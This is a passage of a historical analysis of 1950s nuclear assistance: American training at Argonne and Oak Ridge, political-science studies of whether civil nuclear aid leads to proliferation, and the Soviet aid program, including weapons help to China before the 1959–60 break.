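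Oak Ridge offered two main courses. From 1959 to 1965, its School of Reactor Technology ran a program for foreigners, with nine months of classes followed by three months of practice in reactor operation or safety analysis. The classes touched on isotope separation, which includes uranium enrichment, and on the separation of reactor products. The Oak Ridge Institute of Nuclear Studies ran the other course, which taught how to handle radioisotopes in about four weeks and reserved 30% of its places for foreigners. About 300 scientists from 46 countries had taken it by 1958. A center in Puerto Rico, which opened in 1957, taught in Spanish and trained about 700 foreigners, mainly for Latin America.

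The AEC ended its courses at Argonne and Oak Ridge in 1965 because universities by then taught the same subjects and foreign students were finding it harder to pay, not because of fears about proliferation.

Many more foreigners came to do research. Between 1955 and February 1977, 13,456 people from outside the Soviet bloc worked at laboratories run by the AEC and its successor. The table gives GAO's figures for Japan, which sent the most people to the three schools, and for several countries that later prompted concern about weapons.

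| Country | Argonne school, 1955–60 | Argonne institute, 1960–65 | Oak Ridge reactor school, 1959–65 | Laboratory research, 1955–77 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 30 | 75 | 16 | 970 |
| India | 15 | 50 | 8 | 1,367 |
| Pakistan | 21 | 3 | 12 | 135 |
| Taiwan | 14 | 7 | 6 | 1,052 |
| Israel | 9 | 5 | 4 | 358 |
| South Africa | 1 | 10 | 5 | 94 |
| Iran | 3 | 3 | 5 | 162 |
| All countries | 413 | 256 | 115 | 13,456 |

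The last column includes a great deal of biology, medicine and basic physics, so it is less alarming than it looks. Oak Ridge examined its list of 1,665 foreign researchers from 73 countries and found that about a tenth had worked on subjects such as reactor physics or metallurgy that might indirectly help a weapons program. It also found that 44 had worked on the plutonium fuel cycle or had probably seen papers or heard discussions about it. Argonne found 17 who had done research related to reprocessing or enrichment. All this work was unclassified. The laboratories screened visitors to protect secrets, and as late as 1979 they gave no preference to people from countries that had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

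### Where the graduates went

Some graduates rose to the top of their countries' programs. GAO lists former Argonne students who became chairman of Pakistan's Atomic Energy Commission, director of Egypt's, and director of South Korea's Atomic Energy Bureau. Former students from Taiwan became secretary general of its Atomic Energy Council and director of its Institute of Nuclear Energy Research. The list also includes a director-general of South Africa's Atomic Energy Board and a general manager of its Uranium Enrichment Corporation.

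Several of these bodies did work connected with weapons. The South African corporation built the plant that enriched uranium for the country's six bombs. Taiwan's institute did weapons-related research until American pressure stopped it in 1988. Pakistan's commission, led by Munir Ahmad Khan, who had studied at Argonne, worked on bomb design. But the enriched uranium for Pakistan's first weapons came from a separate organization led by A. Q. Khan, who had trained in Europe and taken centrifuge designs from the Netherlands.

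The list is weak evidence that American courses caused the graduates' success, because GAO chose its examples to show how successful some graduates had been. In a country with few nuclear specialists, almost any senior official would have studied abroad, and someone who had trained in Britain or France instead might have risen to the same post. The US government could not have made a fuller comparison, because by 1979 it no longer routinely tracked its former trainees.

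GAO concluded that nobody could accurately estimate how much training had contributed to the spread of nuclear weapons. There was no way to establish the intentions of trainees or their governments, and the data and methods needed to measure the risk did not exist. IAEA officials took the same view of the agency's own fellowships.

American officials were more confident, reasoning that even trained specialists could not build a bomb without enough plutonium or HEU, so controls should concentrate on material. A 1964 experiment at Lawrence Livermore Laboratory gave this argument some support. The laboratory asked a few physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from unclassified sources. According to the public preface to the results, almost everything needed to design and build a plutonium weapon was in the open literature, which would leave material as the main obstacle.

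But the argument is much stronger for bomb design than for the subjects taught at Argonne. Reprocessing is a way of getting plutonium, so a person who has learned it can help remove the obstacle the officials relied on. GAO made a related point about staffing. Only 75 of some 1,150 weapons staff at Livermore and Los Alamos specialized in nuclear engineering, nuclear physics or a similar field, but the United States had been producing weapons material for decades, and a country starting from nothing would have a greater need for such specialists.

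Laboratory and industry officials also argued that foreigners learned only what was already in print. That was largely true, because the AEC had published so much. But reading about a method does not equip someone to carry it out. University teachers told GAO that their students could not build a reprocessing plant from classroom principles without further information and experience. Laboratory work could supply some of that experience, though few foreigners received it in the most sensitive fields.

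The IAEA took over part of the training after 1958. By 1976 it had awarded 5,713 fellowships, including 65 for reprocessing. More than half of those were awarded in 1975, the year after India's nuclear explosion, and India and Argentina received the most. In 1977 the agency's governing board decided that countries had to accept safeguards on the facilities that would benefit before receiving training in sensitive technologies.

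### The statistical studies

Political scientists have since compared many countries over many years to see whether civil nuclear assistance leads to weapons. It could do so by providing skills and material, by creating a nuclear establishment that lobbies for a bomb, or by giving a government a respectable reason to buy equipment it wants for weapons.

Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, argued that civil nuclear aid makes a weapons program cheaper and more likely to succeed, and that the temptation to start one grows when a country faces military threats. His main measure was the number of civil cooperation agreements a country had accumulated, excluding those on nuclear safety. He followed countries until they began weapons programs and found that those with more agreements were more likely to begin one and eventually to acquire weapons. The result held even for aid that looks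 harmless, such as training scientists or supplying research reactors, and he concluded that no such assistance is "proliferation-proof."

The following year Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues (2010) replied to Fuhrmann in the same journal, in *Correspondence*. Kroenig's research had dealt with a much narrower category, which he called sensitive assistance: help with weapon design, transfers of significant quantities of weapons material, and help in building enrichment or reprocessing plants. He identified six suppliers and twelve recipients. Most of Atoms for Peace, including the supply of 1-megawatt pool reactors, falls outside this definition, although the consultant's work at Eurochemic comes close to meeting it.

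A third study, Brown and Kaplow's *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014), examined IAEA aid by comparing countries year by year from 1972 to 2000. Brown and Kaplow counted each country's active IAEA projects on reactors and on the earlier stages of the fuel cycle, such as uranium mining and fuel fabrication. They then estimated how the count affected the probability that the country would have a weapons program a year later, allowing for military disputes, alliances, trade and other influences.

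An increase from the average of 0.7 projects to 4.1 raised that probability about fivefold, from a very low 0.14% to 0.75%. For a country with Iran's characteristics in 2000, a similar increase added 12 percentage points. Once Brown and Kaplow included IAEA projects, neither bilateral agreements nor sensitive assistance had a statistically significant effect, meaning one too large to easily attribute to chance. That does not refute Fuhrmann or Kroenig, whose data go back to the 1940s and who asked somewhat different questions.

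Miller (2017) reached a more reassuring result in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*. Countries that built or operated nuclear power plants were not significantly more likely than others to pursue nuclear weapons. Among countries that did pursue them, those with power programs were not significantly more likely to succeed. Miller accepts that a power program adds technical capacity but argues that politics offsets it. Foreign suppliers, inspectors and intelligence agencies watch such a program closely, and a country that depends on imported fuel and equipment has more to lose from sanctions.

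Hymans (2011) goes further, arguing that civil cooperation can often hold back a developing country's capacity to build weapons. His case is Yugoslavia, which sent 15 people to the Argonne institute and 128 to American laboratories, and never built a bomb. A single country can show that this is possible, but not how often it happens.

All these results depend on how well researchers can measure aid. A cumulative count gives a small research agreement the same weight as one for a power station and treats the benefits of both as permanent. Keeley, who has spent about four decades compiling such agreements, warns that a signature does not show that anything happened afterwards. His 2024 list has 4,844 entries, more than twice as many as the 2009 version, and he advises scholars to update any findings based on the older one. Fuhrmann's data set of about 2,470 cases is much closer in size to the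 older list, so his analysis would be worth repeating with the new data.

A harder problem is that some governments may have sought aid because they already wanted weapons. A government that wants a bomb has good reason to ask for reactors, training and help with fuel, so aid and weapons programs would be correlated even if the aid had no effect. Brown and Kaplow think influence probably runs in both directions. They tried to control for general enthusiasm for nuclear technology by including each country's other IAEA projects and whether it generated nuclear electricity. Fuhrmann's method excludes agreements signed after a weapons program began. Neither approach can account for a government that privately wanted the option of building weapons years before it authorized any work.

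Suppliers' choices create a similar difficulty, because an ally with dangerous neighbors is an attractive partner and also has more reason than most to want a bomb. In a companion study of more than 2,000 agreements, *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side* (2009), Fuhrmann found little sign that concern about proliferation determined who received aid. Strategic interests, such as strengthening an alliance, explained suppliers' choices better.

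Fuhrmann's study is the most relevant to the 1950s because it covers the period and includes training and research reactors. But it combines American research agreements with hundreds of later deals by many suppliers. Brown and Kaplow's data begin in 1972. Miller's finding concerns power plants, which hardly any partner had in the 1950s, and the sanctions he describes became a serious threat only later. Kaplow tested whether statistical models of proliferation built on one period can predict it in another, and found that the causes of proliferation have changed over time, so applying results from the 1980s to the 1950s is risky.

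At the end of 1959, 42 countries had American agreements in force. One of them, Britain, already had the bomb. Four others later built one: France, Pakistan, South Africa and, most experts believe, Israel. France had begun its weapons work before its agreement took effect. The other 37 never built a bomb, though several explored the idea.

India is missing from this count because it had no agreement until 1963. It did not need one to send people for training, and Indians took 73 places at the three schools, more than any other nationality except the Japanese.

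## The Soviet sharing program

The Soviet Union first offered nuclear aid before the United States had signed a single Agreement for Cooperation. On 18 January 1955, Soviet newspapers published a government declaration offering "scientific, technical and production aid to other states" that wanted to begin nuclear research (quoted in *Soviet Atomic Energy Agreements*, 1961). The program reached far fewer countries than Atoms for Peace, but in China it grew within three years into direct help with developing a bomb.

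### Why Moscow began to share

In *The Soviet Union and the Atom*, a RAND Corporation study based mostly on published Soviet and East European sources, Jonas (1958) attributed the Soviet decision to share nuclear technology largely to pressure from abroad and from Soviet scientists. American competition mattered most, because once Congress had opened the way for exports in 1954, Soviet leaders could not let the United States win over every country without a nuclear program.

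The Soviet Union's allies were also asking for a share of its nuclear technology. Since the war, Eastern Europe had supplied the Soviet bomb project with scientists, instruments and uranium, some of it as war reparations. The region had received only a few isotopes for its own use, and had to buy them. Czechoslovak scientists had even begun to build a reactor by themselves.

Soviet physicists wanted to publish their work and meet foreign colleagues. In July 1954 a commission under Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the bomb project, reported that Soviet research had fallen behind in parts of nuclear physics, partly because Soviet scientists had no contact with those abroad.

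By then the government could be more generous. Stalin had died in 1953, and his successors were using trade and aid to gain influence abroad. The military program no longer needed all the country's uranium and nuclear scientists. In June 1954 a 5-megawatt nuclear power station began supplying electricity, and Soviet propagandists contrasted it with American bombs.

The historian David Holloway, who later worked with Soviet archives, writes in *The Soviet Union and the Creation of the International Atomic Energy Agency* that the Soviet government did not want the United States to dominate peaceful nuclear work around the world. It expected the IAEA to bring political influence and scientific contacts, and it supported India and other developing countries in opposing safeguards. This fits Jonas's explanation, although it concerns the IAEA more than Soviet aid to individual allies.

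### What the 1955 agreements promised

The January offer went to China, Poland, Czechoslovakia, Romania and East Germany. In April the Soviet government extended it to Hungary and Bulgaria, and by the end of May it had signed agreements with all its principal allies. Albania, which had no known uranium, received no offer. For 1955 and 1956 the Soviet Union undertook to:

- supply a research reactor and a cyclotron, a machine that accelerates charged particles for experiments;
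- send specialists to assemble the equipment and start it up;
- deliver radioisotopes until the reactor could make them;
- provide the technical documents free of charge;
- train the partner's specialists at Soviet institutes and universities.

The six European allies all chose similar reactors, rated at 2,000 kilowatts of heat, that used enriched fuel and ordinary water. The reactors resembled the American pool reactors and, like them, made very little plutonium.

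China received a 6.5-megawatt reactor that could run at 10 megawatts if necessary. It used heavy water and uranium enriched to only 2%. With natural uranium, a reactor running at 6.5 megawatts would produce about 2 kg of plutonium a year, and the slight enrichment would have lowered the output. At that power, the Chinese reactor would therefore have needed more than four years of continuous operation to make 8 kg, the amount the IAEA uses as its measure for one weapon.

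Each partner was officially free to choose its reactor, but Soviet hosts showed a heavy-water reactor only to the Chinese delegation. The Europeans saw just the power station and a small light-water reactor at Moscow State University. The cyclotrons were also modest and accelerated alpha particles to 25 million electronvolts, less than a prewar machine at Berkeley in California did.

Partners had to pay for this equipment. A Soviet speaker at the 1955 Geneva conference said they would be charged only the cost of manufacture, but governments that had delivered uranium for years without payment objected even to that. Poland was still negotiating in December 1956, when its minister for atomic energy said that the Soviets had agreed to revise their prices, aiming to lower them. The Polish reactor eventually cost about $1 million, and Poland received no equivalent of the $350,000 grants that the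 United States paid towards its partners' reactors.

Delivery was slow, and no reactor was running by the end of 1956. Romania's started in July 1957, Czechoslovakia's in September and East Germany's in December. The Polish and Chinese reactors followed in mid-1958, and Hungary's in April 1959. Bulgaria was still waiting for its reactor when Jonas finished her study in November 1958.

### Control without inspectors

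The terms Jonas reported did not include inspections like those in the American agreements. She argued that Moscow still kept close control because it feared a "fourth country" problem, meaning another nuclear-armed state after the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain. Small reactors and slow deliveries kept the allies' programs at an early stage. Soviet engineers stayed on in Romania as instructors, and exchange agreements between academies of science gave Soviet scientists a reason to be in other allies' institutes.

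The Soviet Union's strongest control was over nuclear material. No other country in the bloc had an enrichment plant, so all of them depended on Soviet fuel. They also had no reprocessing plants and had to send used fuel back to the Soviet Union, so they could not keep the plutonium in it. A written clause in the American lease had the same effect. After the Hungarian uprising of 1956, Moscow began paying Eastern European countries a "fair and mutually beneficial price" for uranium ore, but they had to spend the money on improving their mines.

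Jonas gives stronger evidence that this dependence existed than that the Soviet Union planned to create it by delaying deliveries. She had no internal Soviet documents, and she acknowledged that the Hungarian uprising and unrest in Poland had held up work. American projects could be slow too. Iran's reactor started up eight years after its agreement took effect, a delay that can be explained without a policy of obstruction.

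The Soviet Union also relaxed its initial refusal to supply power reactors. In July 1956 it agreed to help East Germany build a nuclear power station, and in January 1957 it agreed to help Czechoslovakia build one. The Czechoslovak design used natural uranium and heavy water, so it could produce far more plutonium than any of the research reactors, which made the return of used fuel much more important. Both governments hoped to have their stations running in 1960, but the East German one started only in 1966 and the Czechoslovak one in 1972.

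### The joint institute at Dubna

In March 1956 the Soviet Union and ten allies founded the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research at Dubna, on the Volga about eighty miles from Moscow. North Vietnam joined in September. The Soviet government donated two existing laboratories. One had a 680-million-electronvolt accelerator, the largest of its type in the world, and the other was building a 10-billion-electronvolt accelerator.

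The members formally governed the institute together, electing its director and each holding a vote on its finance committee. But the director, Dmitri Blokhintsev, was a Soviet physicist with power to hire and dismiss staff, and Soviet scientists headed all five laboratories. The other members paid 52.75% of the running costs, including 20% from China, but in September 1956 only 20 to 50 of the 1,300 staff came from those countries.

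Jonas considered this a poor return on their money because the institute specialized in high-energy physics, which had no direct connection with the power stations the East Europeans wanted, and because it kept advanced research on Soviet soil. Shen and Xia (2012), whose history *Between Aid and Restriction* draws on Chinese and Russian archives, rated Dubna much more highly. In their view, it provided much of the theory and trained staff on which China's weapons program was built. The physicist Wang Ganchang, who worked there from 1956 to 1960, recalled that Soviet colleagues answered the Chinese visitors' questions and tried to get them equipment quickly.

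The two assessments are compatible because the partners wanted different things. A country that needed engineers to run a power station gained little from training in theoretical physics, but a government planning a bomb could benefit from a few very able physicists, even if their research at Dubna had nothing to do with weapons.

### India, Yugoslavia and Egypt

Soviet officials hinted at nuclear aid to many countries outside the bloc but made few firm offers. India was an early target. Its leading nuclear scientist, Homi Bhabha, spent two weeks touring Soviet institutes in September 1955, and the two governments talked again when Soviet leaders visited India later that year. Public mention of the talks then stopped. Jonas concluded that the two governments could not agree on terms, although she had no record of what either side asked for. India was in a good position to refuse, since it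 had large deposits of thorium, which can be turned into nuclear fuel, and was already getting help from the West.

Yugoslavia, a communist country outside the Soviet bloc, signed an agreement with Moscow in January 1956 for a heavy-water reactor like China's. It would pay world market prices and own the fuel instead of leasing it. Relations worsened later that year, and construction began only after they improved in 1957. The Yugoslavs decided to build a cyclotron and a very low-power reactor on their own. Aleksandar Ranković, who chaired their atomic energy commission, complained about the cost and restrictions of both Soviet and American aid.

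Egypt received more, as part of a wider Soviet effort to win influence there. In February 1956, the Soviet Union agreed to equip a nuclear laboratory, train Egyptian specialists and help prospect for uranium. The two governments soon added a 2,000-kilowatt reactor, which Egypt could pay for with credit from an existing trade agreement. After the research center opened at Inshas, near Cairo, the Jewish Telegraphic Agency reported a further agreement under which Moscow would send equipment and technicians.

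### China: civil aid, 1954–57

China had wanted a bomb from the start, and Mao Zedong asked for help with nuclear energy and nuclear weapons when Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet party leader, visited Beijing in October 1954. Khrushchev replied that a weapons program would cost too much and that China already had Soviet nuclear protection. He offered a small research reactor instead. Shen and Xia argue that he made even this offer because he was competing for power in Moscow and wanted Mao's support.

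On 15 January 1955, days before the Soviet declaration, Chinese leaders approved a nuclear weapons program. Mao told them that China could succeed without Soviet aid, but that with it "we must achieve success!" An accord signed on 20 January provided for joint uranium prospecting and gave China first claim on the ore. The agreement on the heavy-water reactor and cyclotron followed on 27 April.

Civil aid then expanded quickly. In August 1955 the Soviet leadership approved help with training nuclear specialists in Beijing and Lanzhou, according to the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Proposal of the USSR Ministry of Higher Education on Providing Assistance* (1955). In January 1956 China asked for one or two complete nuclear industrial plants, Soviet advisers to draw up a development plan, and eight isotope laboratories. The Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Request by the Chinese leadership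 to the Soviet Leadership for Help* (1956) mentions defense only once, in a list of uses for isotopes. In August 1956 the two governments signed an agreement on building up China's nuclear industry.

Soviet officials knew that China wanted to learn how to make material for a bomb. Ivan Arkhipov, who led the Soviet specialists in China, recalled that Chinese officials had repeatedly described this as their main purpose. The Soviet side did not respond. A team of able Soviet scientists led by the physicist Evgeny Vorobyev arrived in May 1957, trained Chinese colleagues to work with enriched uranium and plutonium, and later helped them obtain a small amount of plutonium from the reactor.

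### China: weapons aid and the break

In June 1957 Khrushchev defeated an attempt by senior colleagues to remove him, and Mao quickly endorsed the result. On 15 October the Soviet Union signed an agreement with China that went far beyond civil aid. The Soviet Union promised to provide a teaching model of an atomic bomb with blueprints, equipment for a uranium enrichment plant, and uranium hexafluoride, the compound that such a plant processes as a gas. The agreement also covered missiles and the design of a test site.

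Shen and Xia believe that Khrushchev personally approved this aid to repay Mao. They base this largely on timing. Moscow had taken more than six months to answer earlier Chinese requests for military technology, but it responded within weeks in July 1957. Other historians have given more weight to Khrushchev's belief in world revolution and China's value as an ally, and he could have had all of these motives.

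The aid had limits even at its height. Soviet weapons scientists could lecture only on a 1951 bomb design, and each could discuss only the part he or she was responsible for. Specialists in other fields were often unsure what they were allowed to say, and some told the Chinese little that was not already in the newspapers. Khrushchev exaggerated when he later claimed that the Soviet Union had kept no secrets from China.

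Relations worsened in the summer of 1958, when China shelled Jinmen, an island held by the government in Taiwan, without consulting Moscow. Khrushchev feared that Mao might draw the Soviet Union into a war with the United States. He was also angry that China delayed handing over an unexploded American missile that Soviet engineers wanted to study. By one Russian account, the bomb model was already waiting in guarded railway cars.

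On 20 June 1959 the Soviet party leadership wrote to China that it was suspending delivery. It explained that news of the transfer could wreck talks with the United States and Britain on a nuclear test ban, and suggested returning to the question in two years. China named its bomb project 596, after the year and month of the letter. Moscow then restricted its remaining specialists further, and by 23 August 1960 all those in the nuclear industry had left, taking important blueprints with them. Only nine of the thirty promised industrial projects were complete, and another nine had to shut down for lack of Soviet equipment and materials.

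China's first bomb, tested on 16 October 1964, used enriched uranium, so its fissile material did not come from the research reactor. Soviet weapons aid had included help with equipping the enrichment plant at Lanzhou, which lasted until July 1960, as well as lectures on bomb design and assistance with missiles and a test site. Kroenig called this kind of aid sensitive assistance in his studies of proliferation. The American research agreements provided nothing similar.

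Civil aid gave China trained people, experience with a reactor and help in finding uranium. The 1956 industrial agreement is harder to classify, because both civil and military programs need uranium processing and fuel plants. Without this earlier preparation, China would probably have needed much longer to use the weapons aid. Shen and Xia conclude that China could not have tested a bomb in 1964 without the Soviet agreements, and that the Soviet withdrawal slowed the program but did not stop it. The first conclusion is about the date of the test. Mao had committed China to a bomb before the reactor or the enrichment equipment arrived, and he might have continued without either.

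The Chinese case also shows a weakness in informal control. In late 1958 Jonas knew only of unconfirmed reports that Moscow had promised China weapons, and she thought any major installations would most likely remain under Soviet control. By then the secret agreement was a year old. Withholding equipment and experts could delay China, but it could not take back what Chinese scientists had already learned.

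### American and Soviet terms compared

By 1958 the Soviet Union had promised research reactors to nine countries: its seven original partners, Yugoslavia and Egypt. North Korea was then sending scientists to Dubna but receiving no other nuclear aid, and it obtained a Soviet research reactor in the 1960s. *Reactors Developed in the USSR and Its Bloc Countries* (Nautilus Institute, 2012) summarizes a US government list of reactors that includes all ten countries. Moscow also offered less than the United States through the IAEA, 50 kg of U-235 compared with 5,000 kg.

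| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | Partner bought the reactor, usually with a $350,000 grant | Partner paid the cost of manufacture; documents were free |
| Fuel | Leased for research reactors; partner returned used fuel | Allies sent used fuel back for reprocessing; Yugoslavia owned its fuel |
| Inspection | Annual reports and AEC visits, later IAEA inspectors | None in the terms Jonas reported; Moscow relied on control of fuel, equipment and expertise |
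| Training | 784 foreign places at three AEC schools, 1955–65, and thousands of research visits | Soviet universities and institutes, sometimes for a fee, and research at Dubna |
| Reach | Agreements with 42 countries in force at the end of 1959; 17 research reactors running abroad by June 1959 | Research reactors promised to nine countries by 1958; at least six running by April 1959 |
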